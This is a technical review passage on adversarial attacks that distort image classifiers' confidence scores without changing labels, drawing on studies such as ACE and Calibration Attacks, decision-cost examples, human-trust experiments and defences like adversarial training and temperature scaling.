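The histograms mentioned earlier show ACE's effects on errors and correct answers separately, for EfficientNet-B0 under the white-box attack at ε = 0.005. Galil and El-Yaniv don't give the average confidence for either group, but their other scores limit how it could have changed.

The Brier score limits the confidence in correct answers. For a correct answer with confidence p, the Brier score is at most 1 − p. For a wrong answer, it is at most 2. EfficientNet-B0's average Brier score after the attack is 0.815. Even if every error had a score of 2, the correct answers would need an average of at least

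$$\frac{0.815 - 0.2233 \times 2}{0.7767} \approx 0.47$$

Their average confidence was therefore at most about 0.53. A well-calibrated network with this accuracy would average at least 0.78 on its correct answers, so lower confidence in correct answers probably accounts for much of the worsening in AURC.

The evidence about errors is less direct. The average negative log-likelihood (NLL) rose from 0.958 to 2.837. Before the attack, the average NLL on errors was at most 0.958/0.2233, or about 4.3. If that average didn't rise, the average on correct answers must have risen to at least 2.4, which corresponds to a typical confidence of about 0.09 or less. That is implausibly low, because even near a boundary, most of the probability is usually split between the correct class and one other, which leaves the correct class well above 0.09. The true class therefore almost certainly lost probability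 on the errors, which is consistent with a rise in confidence in the wrong class. But NLL doesn't show how much of that probability went to the predicted class.

These results show that one gradient direction per image is enough to reverse the confidence ranking on ImageNet without changing any predicted label. They are not evidence that ordinary FGSM makes a network more confident in its mistakes, because ACE uses the true labels to choose a different sign for right and wrong predictions.

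The need for true labels also makes a large-scale attack harder. Galil and El-Yaniv suggest that an attacker could use the predictions of another accurate model instead. However, the attack would fail on errors that the two models share, because the attacker would treat the wrong answer as correct and lower the network's confidence in it. An attacker might also ignore the true labels, raising confidence whenever the network predicts one class and lowering it whenever the network predicts another.

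### Four calibration attacks

Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024), in *Calibration Attacks*, study four attacks that must also keep the predicted label:

- The underconfidence attack reduces the gap between the highest probability and the second highest.
- The overconfidence attack raises the highest probability towards 1.
- The maximum miscalibration attack uses the overconfidence attack on wrong answers and the underconfidence attack on right ones, as ACE does.
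- The random confidence attack picks a random target between 1/K and 1 for each image, where K is the number of classes, and moves confidence up or down towards it.

All four attacks are iterative. The black-box version uses Square Attack, which tries random square-shaped changes to the image and keeps a change only if confidence moves in the intended direction and the label stays the same. This version needs the network's probabilities, whereas black-box ACE needs only the predicted labels. The white-box version uses projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats small gradient-sign steps within a limit on the total change.

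Obadinma and colleagues allowed up to 1,000 iterations for the black-box attacks and 10 for the white-box ones. Both kinds of attack used an ε of 0.05, or about 13 grey levels if pixels run from 0 to 1. They attacked ResNet-50 and a Vision Transformer (ViT), which processes an image as a sequence of patches. Both networks started from ImageNet weights and were tested on CIFAR-100, Caltech-101 (photographs of objects in 101 classes) and GTSRB (German traffic signs in 43 classes). The main results come from 500 test images per dataset, with three training runs of each network.

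### The upper limit on calibration error

The maximum miscalibration attack is designed to make the expected calibration error (ECE) as large as possible. Obadinma and colleagues prove that the ECE of a network with accuracy q and K classes cannot exceed 1 − q/K.

The proof considers right and wrong answers separately. A share 1 − q of the answers is wrong. Their confidence can't exceed 1, and their accuracy is 0, so the largest possible gap is 1. The remaining share q is right, with an accuracy of 1. The largest of K probabilities can't be below 1/K, so the gap for right answers is at most 1 − 1/K. If the two groups fall into different bins, the total is

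$$\text{ECE}_{\max} = q\left(1 - \frac{1}{K}\right) + (1 - q) \times 1 = 1 - \frac{q}{K}$$

For the ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, with q = 0.881 and K = 100, the limit is 0.991. The black-box attack reached 0.606. Obadinma and colleagues attribute shortfalls of this kind to the limited number of iterations, but more iterations might not help much. The attack on right answers reduces the gap between the top two probabilities and stops once it is below 0.01. The attack can therefore stop when two classes have a probability of almost 0.5 each, before confidence falls to 1/K. If every right answer ended at 0.5 and every wrong one at 1, the ECE would be 1 − q/2, or 0.56, which is close to the measured 0.606.

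### Results by network and dataset

The first table gives the black-box results Obadinma and colleagues report. Each cell contains the ECE followed by the average confidence over all images.

| Network, dataset (accuracy) | Before | Underconfidence | Overconfidence | Maximum miscalibration | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 (0.881) | 0.052 / 0.916 | 0.540 / 0.465 | 0.124 / 0.996 | 0.606 / 0.502 | 0.558 / 0.514 |
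| ResNet-50, Caltech-101 (0.966) | 0.035 / 0.936 | 0.361 / 0.605 | 0.028 / 0.992 | 0.397 / 0.618 | 0.344 / 0.638 |
| ResNet-50, GTSRB (0.972) | 0.019 / 0.980 | 0.396 / 0.591 | 0.029 / 0.998 | 0.419 / 0.597 | 0.399 / 0.599 |
| ViT, CIFAR-100 (0.935) | 0.064 / 0.882 | 0.572 / 0.404 | 0.043 / 0.974 | 0.616 / 0.431 | 0.549 / 0.471 |
| ViT, Caltech-101 (0.961) | 0.137 / 0.825 | 0.426 / 0.536 | 0.081 / 0.881 | 0.415 / 0.551 | 0.364 / 0.598 |
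| ViT, GTSRB (0.947) | 0.040 / 0.922 | 0.459 / 0.498 | 0.029 / 0.976 | 0.519 / 0.509 | 0.454 / 0.538 |

The second table gives the white-box results in the same format.

| Network, dataset | Underconfidence | Overconfidence | Maximum miscalibration | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | 0.213 / 0.747 | 0.072 / 0.951 | 0.187 / 0.746 | 0.187 / 0.759 |
| ResNet-50, Caltech-101 | 0.388 / 0.599 | 0.018 / 0.984 | 0.375 / 0.591 | 0.353 / 0.619 |
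| ResNet-50, GTSRB | 0.233 / 0.752 | 0.020 / 0.991 | 0.226 / 0.750 | 0.217 / 0.763 |
| ViT, CIFAR-100 | 0.277 / 0.671 | 0.045 / 0.928 | 0.260 / 0.675 | 0.236 / 0.699 |
| ViT, Caltech-101 | 0.489 / 0.472 | 0.086 / 0.879 | 0.488 / 0.473 | 0.435 / 0.527 |
| ViT, GTSRB | 0.321 / 0.641 | 0.037 / 0.936 | 0.302 / 0.645 | 0.292 / 0.657 |

The white-box attacks usually do less damage than the black-box ones, even though they use the network's own gradient. Obadinma and colleagues explain that the most powerful gradient updates tend to change the label, so the attack can't use them. They weaken each update by applying it to only part of the image. The best dropout rate was 0.95 for lowering confidence but only 0.2 for raising it, which makes sense if raising confidence in the predicted class rarely changes the label.

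The overconfidence attack is the most relevant to confidence in existing errors, yet it looks harmless or even beneficial when measured by ECE. It lowered ECE in four of the six black-box cases. The ViT on CIFAR-100, for example, had an accuracy of 0.935 but an average clean confidence of only 0.882. The attack raised average confidence to 0.974, which is closer to the accuracy, and cut ECE from 0.064 to 0.043. If an attack raised every confidence to 1, ECE would equal the error rate, so a highly accurate network could assign a confidence of 1 to every mistake and still have a low ECE.

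### Recovering confidence in the errors

Obadinma and colleagues don't report average confidence separately for right and wrong answers in these results. A lower limit on confidence in the errors follows from their figures, however. Let r be the average confidence in right answers, w the average confidence in wrong answers and C the average over both. Then

$$C = q\,r + (1 - q)\,w, \qquad \text{ECE} \le q\,(1 - r) + (1 - q)\,w$$

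The second expression is the average gap between confidence and correctness for individual answers. Sorting the answers into bins can make some of these gaps cancel, so ECE can be smaller than this average but never larger. Adding the two expressions eliminates r and gives

$$w \ge \frac{\text{ECE} + C - q}{2\,(1 - q)}$$

For ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 under the black-box maximum miscalibration attack, w is at least (0.606 + 0.502 − 0.881)/0.238, or about 0.95. Subtracting the expressions instead shows that r is at most about 0.44. The network was therefore more than twice as confident in its errors as in its correct answers. For the ViT on the same dataset, w is at least 0.86 and r is at most 0.40.

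The overconfidence attack gives a similar figure for ResNet-50. The model's average confidence over all CIFAR-100 images was 0.996, and 11.9% of its answers were wrong. Even if its confidence in every correct answer were 1, its confidence in the wrong answers would still average about 0.97.

These limits apply only to confidence in the errors after the attack. Before the attack, confidence in the same errors was probably below the overall clean average of 0.916, because networks are usually less confident when they are wrong. If so, both attacks raised it, but the published averages don't show by how much. The white-box figures are less informative. Those for the maximum miscalibration attack on ResNet-50 and CIFAR-100 show only that confidence in the errors averaged at least 0.22.

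A classifier's confidence in its wrong predictions can become very high while every label stays the same. However, this result comes from a search of up to 1,000 iterations with a much larger ε than white-box ACE needed on ImageNet. A single FGSM step may raise confidence by much less.

### Raising confidence takes more work than lowering it

Obadinma and colleagues also measured how many queries the black-box attack needed to move confidence by about ten percentage points. For ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, images that started near 0.90 needed an average of 8.5 queries to lower confidence and 36.5 to raise it. For images that started near 0.80, the averages were much closer, at 6.5 queries to lower confidence and 9.8 to raise it.

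Softmax explains part of this difference. In a two-class model, lowering confidence from 0.90 to 0.80 requires a change of 0.8 in the logit margin, while raising it from 0.90 to 0.99 requires 2.4. From a starting confidence of 0.80, the changes are about 0.5 to reach 0.70 and 0.8 to reach 0.90, a ratio of 1.5, which matches the ratio of the query counts. But for the ViT on CIFAR-100, the attack needed 8.8 queries to lower confidence from 0.80 and 55.8 to raise it, so softmax can't be the only cause.

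These tests include right and wrong answers. Errors that start with low confidence should be easier to raise than the figures for 0.90 suggest.

Network size had no clear effect on how miscalibrated the classifier became. Under the maximum miscalibration attack on CIFAR-100, ECE reached 0.531 for ResNet-18, 0.606 for ResNet-50 and 0.539 for ResNet-152. The attack needed more queries on the larger networks, averaging 52.9, 72.9 and 80.5 respectively.

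Obadinma and colleagues also describe a 2023 attack by Zeng and colleagues that adds manipulated examples, with their original labels, to the training data instead of altering test images. The trained network then becomes highly confident around chosen images that lie outside its normal data.

### Confidence-raising steps as a defence

ODIN, the detector of unfamiliar images described earlier, also uses a confidence-raising step. The network classifies the original image, and ODIN uses the altered one only to accept or reject that answer, so the predictions stay the same. ACE can ruin a confidence ranking because it moves confidence in right and wrong answers in opposite directions. Since ODIN raises confidence for every image, it can improve the ranking only if some images gain more than others.

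The evidence for this difference concerns familiar and unfamiliar images, and comes from Liang and colleagues and from *Generalized ODIN* (2020), which adapts their method. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) reports that ODIN's other component, temperature scaling, generally improves the separation more than the step does.

The temperature also changes the direction of the step, because Liang and colleagues divide the logits by it before computing the gradient. At the high temperatures they use, the probabilities of all classes are almost equal, so the step raises the predicted class's logit relative to a plain average of all the logits. The ordinary confidence-raising step gives more weight to the most probable rivals. If a close rival's logit rises faster than the predicted class's, ordinary softmax confidence can fall even though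 ODIN's score rises.

ODIN uses very small steps. Liang and colleagues use ε = 0.0012 in their main example, measured on the scale of the network's inputs. They choose ε from 21 values between 0 and 0.004, using 1,000 held-out images from each unfamiliar dataset. They report that the choice of tuning dataset seems unimportant, but a user may not have any unfamiliar images. *Generalized ODIN* chooses ε without such images.

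The benefit also depends on the network. With a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100, thresholding ordinary confidence wrongly accepted 67.8% of Tiny ImageNet crops, and ODIN wrongly accepted 17.3%. With a Wide ResNet trained on the same dataset, the figures were 66.6% and 43.9%. In both tests, the threshold accepted 95% of the familiar images.

Detecting a mistake on a familiar image is a different problem, and Granese, Romanelli and colleagues (2021), in *DOCTOR*, address it directly. DOCTOR has two rules for rejecting an answer that is probably wrong. One estimates the chance of error as 1 minus the softmax confidence, so it is equivalent to an ordinary confidence threshold. The other uses the probabilities of all the classes and rejects the answer if

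$$\frac{1 - \sum_k p_k^2}{\sum_k p_k^2} > \gamma$$

The user chooses the threshold γ. For the fox that the network mistakes for a dog, with probabilities of 0.20, 0.50 and 0.30, the left-hand side is 1.63. If the probabilities were 0.01, 0.50 and 0.49, it would be 1.04. Softmax confidence is 0.50 in both cases, but the second rule gives a higher risk score when the remaining probability is more spread out.

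Like softmax confidence, both rules are vulnerable to attacks that raise confidence. As the predicted class's probability approaches 1, so does the sum of squares, and the left-hand side approaches zero. DOCTOR would then accept the wrong prediction at any positive γ.

Granese and colleagues test DOCTOR in one setting where it uses only the network's probabilities and another where it can also compute gradients and alter the image first, as ODIN does. In the second setting, they report that DOCTOR rejects up to 4% fewer correct answers than competing methods. They compare it there with other detectors, not with DOCTOR on unaltered images, so the result doesn't show whether altering the image raises confidence more for right answers than for wrong ones.

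Liang and colleagues' finding about familiar images doesn't settle this either, because a network can misclassify a familiar image. With two classes, the step raises the logit margin by an amount that depends on the total size of the margin's gradient. If that size were the same for every image, the step would raise confidence in every error without changing how the images rank by confidence. If it tended to be larger for correct answers, the step could improve the ranking and lower AURC while still making the network more confident in its mistakes.

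## Why confident errors matter for decisions

A network's higher confidence in its mistakes does harm only if a person or program acts on the confidence score. Commonly, a system accepts a prediction if its confidence is above a threshold and otherwise sends the image to a person or to a larger, slower model. *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks* (Emde, Pinto and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of medical diagnosis, where the score can determine whether to trust the classifier or defer to an expert. If an attack raises the confidence of a wrong diagnosis above the threshold, the system accepts it without consulting the expert.

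### The acceptance rule

Suppose that acting on a wrong prediction costs C_error, that a review costs C_review, and that reviewers always find the right answer. If p is the probability that the prediction is right, accepting it costs (1 − p)·C_error on average. Accepting is cheaper than reviewing when

$$(1-p)\,C_{error} < C_{review}, \quad \text{or} \quad p > 1 - \frac{C_{review}}{C_{error}}$$

If an error is 5 times as bad as having to review a prediction, the system should accept predictions with a probability above 0.8. If an error is 100 times as bad, the threshold is 0.99. *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023) points out that in cancer detection a misdiagnosis is worse than a manual check by a doctor, so a high threshold would make sense.

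Reviewers also make mistakes. If they are wrong with probability h, a review costs C_review + h·C_error on average, and the threshold falls by h, for example from 0.8 to 0.75 when h = 0.05. The same formula works when the reviewer is another model, with C_review as the cost of running it and h as its error rate on the images it receives. An attack on the first network can raise that error rate, because images altered to fool one network often fool others.

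In practice, p is unknown, so the system uses softmax confidence instead, which is reasonable only if the network is well calibrated. Suppose an attack raises confidence in a wrong answer to 0.97. With an error cost of 5, the rule gives an expected cost of 0.15 for accepting the answer, but the actual cost is 5.

A stricter threshold is harder to cross. In a two-class model, an error that starts at a confidence of 0.60 needs its logit margin to rise by about 1.0 to pass 0.8, by 2.5 to pass 0.95 and by 4.2 to pass 0.99. The one-grey-level step in the earlier invented example raised the margin by 2.95, enough to pass the first two thresholds. But a system has a threshold of 0.99 only because its errors are very harmful, so the few that pass do more harm than those in a system with a lower threshold.

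### What an attack adds to the cost

An invented system classifies 1,000 images with 76% accuracy. It has a review cost of 1, an error cost of 5 and a confidence threshold of 0.8. The table compares its normal operation with two attacks that leave every label unchanged. One attack raises the confidence of 100 wrong answers above the threshold, and the other lowers the confidence of 300 correct answers below it.

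| | Before | 100 errors gain confidence | 300 correct answers lose confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted and correct | 600 | 600 | 300 |
| Accepted and wrong | 20 | 120 | 20 |
| Sent for review | 380 | 280 | 680 |
| Error rate among accepted answers | 3.2% | 16.7% | 6.3% |
| Total cost | 480 | 880 | 780 |
| Top-1 accuracy | 76% | 76% | 76% |

Before the attack, reviews cost 380 and the 20 accepted errors cost 100. Reviewing every image would cost 1,000 and accepting every answer would cost 1,200, so using the confidence score saves at least 520. If 100 more errors skip review, the saving shrinks to 120. At 130, the saving is gone, and reviewing every image would cost no more than using the score.

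Each wrong answer that passes the threshold adds 4 to the cost, because the operator saves the cost of a review but incurs the cost of an error. A correct answer that falls below the threshold adds only 1. An attack that lowers confidence in correct answers therefore has to affect four times as many images to add the same cost, but there are usually many more correct answers than wrong ones.

It mainly affects the reviewers, whose workload rises 79%, from 380 images to 680. If they can handle only 400, the other 280 have to wait. The operator could lower the threshold to clear the backlog, but that would also let more errors through. An attack that made both changes at once, as ACE is designed to do, would bring the cost to 1,180, more than the cost of reviewing everything.

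### Why a monitor that watches accuracy misses this

Top-1 accuracy is the same in all three columns, so an operator who tracks only accuracy has no reason to investigate. Emde and colleagues show how much else can change while accuracy stays constant. They attacked a ResNet-50 on ImageNet at ε = 2/255 without changing any predicted label, and measured a version of ECE whose bins hold equal numbers of predictions.

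| Attack, with labels unchanged | Calibration error (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 3.70 |
| Raise confidence in the predicted class | 23.72 |
| Lower confidence in the predicted class | 25.17 |
| Lower confidence in the true class | 47.23 |
| Raise confidence in the true class | 1.06 |

If the network's confidence were 1 on every image, the 23.72% would equal its error rate. It is close to the 24% error rate of a ResNet-50 with 76% accuracy, so this attack probably made the network almost certain of its wrong predictions as well as its correct ones.

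The two attacks that lower confidence differ only on images the network gets wrong, so the gap between 25.17% and 47.23% must come from those images. Lowering confidence in the true class almost certainly left the network more confident in those errors than lowering confidence in the predicted class did, though perhaps not more confident than it was before the attack.

Tracking calibration as well as accuracy would reveal most of these changes, although Obadinma and colleagues show that some overconfidence attacks lower ECE. Tracking calibration also gives an attacker another target. Emde and colleagues note that an operator who sees abnormal calibration may withdraw the model for investigation, at considerable cost, so someone could attack calibration just to take the service offline.

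Both kinds of monitoring need true labels, which often arrive late or not at all. If the only labels come from reviewers, the attack on the 1,000 images makes the network look more accurate. Before the attack, reviewers find that the network classified 160 of the 380 images they see correctly, or 42%. After the attack, 100 errors skip review, so they find 160 correct out of 280, or 57%. Reviewers also have fewer images to check, which the operator may see as an improvement.

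Some operators estimate accuracy from average confidence when they have no labels. If each of the 100 errors gained 0.4 in confidence, that estimate would rise from 76% to 80%. Checking a random sample of accepted answers would be more useful. In a sample of 50, the operator should expect one or two errors before the attack and about eight after it.

### How people respond to confidence scores

Software applies a confidence threshold the same way every time, but people who see a confidence score can ignore it. Obadinma and colleagues cite two experiments as evidence that people rely more on an AI system when its scores are high, and a third as evidence that confident errors cause over-reliance and damage trust. The cited papers support these claims to different degrees.

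Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, asked 72 people to predict from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. After 20 practice trials, each participant completed 40 more. In each of these, they made their own prediction, then chose between it and the model's. Some participants saw how many times out of ten the model was right on similar cases.

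Seeing the model's confidence score made participants choose its answer more often when the score was above 80%, but made little difference when it was between 50% and 80%. This interaction was strong (F(4, 256) = 15.8, p < .001, partial eta squared of about 0.20), accounting for about a fifth of the variation not due to other effects. Participants also followed high scores when they had to choose without seeing the model's prediction.

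Zhang and colleagues had checked that the scores were well calibrated, so it was sensible for people to follow high ones. Doing so still didn't improve final accuracy, probably because the cases that were hard for the model were also hard for people. If an attack raised the scores on wrong answers, the habit of following high scores would lead people to accept those answers.

*When Confidence Meets Accuracy* (Rechkemmer and Yin, 2022) reports a much weaker effect on behaviour. Its 1,224 participants each predicted the outcomes of 40 speed dates with a model's help. For the same predicted labels, one group saw confidence scores between 0.5 and 0.8, and another saw scores between 0.8 and 1. This resembles a confidence-raising attack because only the score changes.

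In the first 20 tasks, high scores raised belief in the model's predictions by 7.2 percentage points among participants whose model was right only 55% of the time. The table gives the effects of high scores for that group, and for all participants in the last 20 tasks, after they had learned how accurate the model had been. Rechkemmer and Yin express these effects as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, with 95% intervals.

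| Measure | First 20 tasks, 55% accurate model | Last 20 tasks, all participants |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that the model is right | 0.72 (0.55 to 0.89) | 0.56 (0.44 to 0.67) |
| Final answer agrees with the model | 0.12 (−0.04 to 0.28) | 0.06 (−0.05 to 0.17) |
| Switches to the model's answer | 0.15 (−0.01 to 0.31) | 0.04 (−0.08 to 0.15) |
| Self-reported trust | 0.00 (−0.16 to 0.16) | 0.02 (−0.09 to 0.14) |

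High confidence clearly changed people's beliefs, but there is no reliable evidence that it changed their behavior, so this paper doesn't support the claim that high scores make people rely more on the AI. The accuracy people had observed had a far larger effect on switching in the last 20 tasks (d = 0.75).

The two experiments may have had different results because of their designs. Each of Zhang and colleagues' participants saw both high and low scores and could use them to decide which answers to trust. Rechkemmer and Yin's participants saw only high scores or only low ones, so the scores were less useful for telling cases apart. An attack on a few images in a mixed set would be more like Zhang and colleagues' experiment.

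Dhuliawala and colleagues studied what happens after people discover confident errors. Across their experiments, 297 people saw a simulated AI system's answers to 60 made-up questions, along with its confidence in each answer. For each question, they judged whether the answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on that judgement and then found out whether they were right. After the tenth question, one group saw five wrong answers with confidences between 70% and 100%.

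That group later bet an average of 5 cents, compared with 7 cents in a control group, and judged the system's answers correctly 78% of the time instead of 89%. Their earnings fell from 5.2 to 4.0 cents per question. Five correct answers with confidences between 10% and 40% reduced earnings slightly less, to 4.2 cents. Confident errors on mathematics questions also reduced bets on trivia questions, and vice versa.

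Confident errors can therefore mislead people at first and, once discovered, make them stop trusting correct answers too. This loss of trust depends on feedback, which these participants got after every question. Without it, people have no reason to become more careful.

In *Trustworthiness Perceptions of Machine Learning Algorithms*, 130 people monitored either a calibrated image classifier or one that was highly confident regardless of accuracy, and they performed better with the calibrated one. *Are you sure about that?* (Capiola, Harris and colleagues, 2025) found that image classifiers with high confidence and low accuracy mostly led to less trust, worse performance and slower decisions.

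A related experiment shows how people might use a confidence threshold. In *Investigating the Effects of Classification Model Error Type on Trust-relevant Criteria*, Harris, Capiola and colleagues gave 130 participants 18 seconds to correct a classifier's labels on a grid of 15 animal pictures. Pictures had a green border if the classifier's confidence was at least 80% and a yellow border if it was lower. All five errors in each grid had yellow borders, so participants knew where to look. Raising an error's confidence from 70% to 90% would turn its border green, and with just over a second per picture, many people would probably miss the error.

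A confident score can also make people surer of their own decisions. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants rated their confidence in their decisions about 0.25 points higher on a seven-point scale when the AI's certainty was high (partial eta squared 0.12). Whether the AI's advice was correct made a smaller difference, about 0.14 points. According to *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026), a randomised experiment by Li and colleagues found that people's self-confidence followed the AI's, even after the AI was removed.

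Other results suggest that overconfident scores don't always lead to worse decisions. In *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025) showed 150 people rain forecasts and asked how likely they would be to cancel an outdoor activity. Calibrating the model cut its ECE from 0.089 to 0.008 but didn't change how much people said they trusted it, and calibration alone didn't bring their decisions closer to its forecasts. The paper also cites a 2022 study by Vodrahalli and colleagues in which making an AI system look overconfident improved people's final accuracy.

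That improvement is plausible if the AI is usually right and people follow it too rarely. Raising confidence only on wrong answers offers no such benefit. *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024) found that underconfident AI led people to disregard its advice, so their accuracy improved less. Overconfident AI had no statistically significant direct effect on how much accuracy improved.

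None of these experiments used adversarial images. A direct test would show people the same wrong predictions with their original confidence scores and with the scores after an attack. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) uses a suitable measure, over-reliance, which is how often users who first disagree with a wrong AI prediction switch to it.

### The objection that changed labels matter more

Many classifiers don't use confidence. appliedAI's *An overview of calibration* gives the example of a system that labels each image as a frog, a cat or a human. Only the highest-scoring class matters, so raising confidence in a wrong answer doesn't change the label. Confidence does matter if the system labels low-confidence images "unknown".

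Even where the confidence score affects the decision, an attacker who can alter the images may do more damage by changing the predicted labels than by changing only the scores. In the 1,000-image example, raising all 220 reviewed errors above the threshold would bring the cost to 1,360, and also sending every correct answer to review would raise it to 1,960. If the attacker could turn every answer into a confident error, the cost would be 5,000. Research has mostly studied attacks that change labels, which are the greater threat when the attacker wants to do as much damage as possible.

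But a changed label does that much damage only if its confidence is high enough to pass the system's threshold. In the 12 cases from Sen and Dasgupta described earlier, 11 predictions had confidence above 0.8 before a single FGSM step, and only one did afterwards. With a threshold of 0.8, the system would send the other 11 cases to a person, so the attack would mostly create extra work. Stronger attacks that take many steps can change the label and then raise confidence in the new one.

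An attacker who already benefits from a classifier's mistake has the most reason to raise its confidence without changing the label. Suppose a classifier wrongly identifies a forged document as genuine, but with a confidence of only 0.60, so the system sends the document to a person for review. The forger needs only a higher score to avoid that review, and a confidence-raising step could provide it.

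Emde and colleagues give a hypothetical example from credit lending, where a model's score can affect the price of a loan as well as the decision to grant it. If the model underestimates risk, more customers default than the lender expects, and if it overestimates risk, the lender's loans become too expensive to compete. Obadinma and colleagues name medical imaging and the screening of calls to child-maltreatment hotlines as areas where distorted scores could do harm, but they measure calibration on research datasets and don't test decisions in those areas. The evidence that such attacks are possible comes from experiments like these, not from a known attack on a system in use.

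## What reduces the effect

Most defences against attacks such as FGSM aim to keep the predicted label correct, which doesn't necessarily protect the confidence score. Under attack, a network can keep many of its correct labels and still assign higher confidence to predictions that were already wrong.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training adds attacked images, with their true labels, to a network's training data. In *Robust Models are less Over-Confident*, Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues (2022) examined how it affects confidence. They paired each of 71 adversarially trained networks from RobustBench, a public leaderboard, with an ordinarily trained network of the same design. They attacked these CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet classifiers with PGD and the black-box Square Attack, then averaged confidence separately over right and wrong predictions.

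On clean CIFAR-10 images, the ordinary networks were highly confident in both right and wrong predictions, and the adversarially trained ones were generally less confident in both. Under PGD, the ordinary networks became more confident in their wrong predictions than in their right ones. The paper shows these average confidences only in plots, but it reports AUC values for two network designs for small images. The AUC here is the chance that a random right prediction has higher confidence than a random wrong one. A value of 0.5 means confidence does not separate the two, and a value near 0 means the wrong prediction almost always has higher confidence.

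| Design and training | Clean | PGD | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ordinary | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.83 |
| ResNet-18, adversarial | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| WideResNet-28-10, ordinary | 0.93 | 0.28 | 0.91 |
| WideResNet-28-10, adversarial | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.98 |

Adversarial training helps greatly under PGD, but slightly weakens the separation on clean images.

Adversarial training lowers accuracy on clean images. On ImageNet, an ordinary ResNet-50 correctly classified 76.13% of clean images and none under PGD at ε = 4/255. Five adversarially trained networks scored between 52.50% and 68.41% on clean images and between 29.43% and 44.75% under PGD. One of them, a ResNet-50 trained on single-step attacks, misclassified 46% of clean images, almost twice as many as the ordinary ResNet-50. It may be less confident in each error, but it makes many more errors. The two networks' average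 confidence in their errors is also calculated over different images, so comparing the averages isn't a paired comparison.

A network can become less confident without becoming better calibrated. Grabinski and colleagues report an average expected calibration error (ECE) on clean images of 0.67 for ordinary CIFAR-10 networks and 0.19 for adversarially trained ones. The 0.67 figure is hard to believe because most of the ordinary networks are about 95% accurate. A network that accurate could have an ECE of 0.67 only if its confidence in correct answers averaged below 0.35, which contradicts the high confidence in the plots. Emde and colleagues found that an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network was worse calibrated than an ordinary one, with a calibration error on clean images of 20.69% compared with 3.06%.

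Emde and colleagues also ran their four label-preserving attacks on an adversarially trained ResNet-50 for ImageNet. Its calibration error was 9.03% on clean images and between 0.91% and 13.54% under attack at ε = 2/255. The attacks produced calibration errors of up to 47.23% in the ordinary network. The 0.91% came from the attack that raises confidence in the predicted class, so the adversarially trained network must have been underconfident on clean images.

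The gap between average confidence and accuracy can't exceed the calibration error, so those figures also imply that the adversarially trained network's average confidence rose by at most about 10 percentage points. If the same attack made the ordinary network almost certain of every answer, as its error of 23.72% suggests, that network's average confidence rose by about 20 points or more. Adversarial training therefore partly protects both labels and confidence.

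### Why ACE can still succeed

Galil and El-Yaniv's *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* concludes that standard adversarial training offers no significant protection against ACE, the attack on the confidence ranking introduced there. The paper compares an ordinary EfficientNet-B0 with one trained using AdvProp, which adds adversarial examples to improve image recognition. The table gives AURC multiplied by 1,000, with ε on the 0 to 1 scale.

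| Attack | Ordinary training | AdvProp |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.1 | 73.4 |
| Black-box, ε = 0.005 | 185.1 | 127.3 |
| Black-box, ε = 0.05 | 300.9 | 295.5 |
| White-box, ε = 0.0005 | 291.5 | 144.7 |
| White-box, ε = 0.005 | 553.3 | 569.9 |

Their conclusion is right for the larger steps. At ε = 0.005, the white-box attack raises the AdvProp network's AURC to within 1% of the worst value possible at its accuracy. But AdvProp helps substantially at ε = 0.0005, where the attack raises AURC by only about a third as much as it does for the ordinary network.

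Galil and El-Yaniv suggest that adversarial training concentrates on examples that have a very high loss or cross the boundary between classes, which need a relatively large ε. ACE damages confidence estimates without crossing the boundary. The same network can therefore look well protected under PGD and badly protected under ACE. As an invented two-class example, suppose an attack can shift a logit margin by up to 1.2. Image A starts with a right answer at a margin of 1.0, and image B starts with a wrong answer at a margin of 0.4.

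| | Before | After PGD | After ACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image A | right, 0.73 | wrong, 0.55 | right, 0.60 |
| Image B | wrong, 0.60 | wrong, 0.83 | wrong, 0.83 |

PGD pushes image A just across the boundary, so the classifier gets it wrong with low confidence, and a confidence threshold can reject the prediction. Images with larger margins stay correct and keep more of their confidence, so ranking predictions by confidence can still separate correct answers from errors well. ACE halves its step so that A keeps its correct label, but A then ranks below the error on B. The error on B gains the same confidence under both attacks.

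The strength of the adversarial training may matter just as much. AdvProp lowered EfficientNet-B0's clean accuracy by only about one percentage point, far less than the drop in the five robust ImageNet networks, so it was probably much milder. The attacks that Emde and colleagues used also preserve labels, and adversarial training did limit them. However, Emde and colleagues measured calibration, whereas AURC depends only on how the confidences are ranked. If a network's confidences are close together, an attack can reverse their order while changing each one only slightly.

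### One temperature for every image

Temperature scaling divides all logits by one number, T, which is chosen on clean images and is the same for every image. It adjusts confidence without changing any labels, so it can't restore a label that an attack has changed.

Temperature scaling divides the logits by a constant T, so with two classes it turns a margin of m into m/T. Suppose an attack raises the margin of a wrong answer from 0.4 to 3.35 and lowers that of a right answer from 3 to 0.5. Restoring the wrong answer's confidence requires T = 8.4 and restoring the right answer's requires T = 0.17, so no single temperature can do both. At T = 4, for example, the wrong answer would have a confidence of 0.70, compared with 0.60 before the attack, and the right one 0.53, compared with 0.95.

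Raising the softmax temperature T lowers confidence in both wrong and correct predictions. In a two-class model, it divides every margin by the same number, so the predictions keep the same order of confidence and the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) doesn't change. With more classes, the order can change somewhat because confidence depends on several logit differences.

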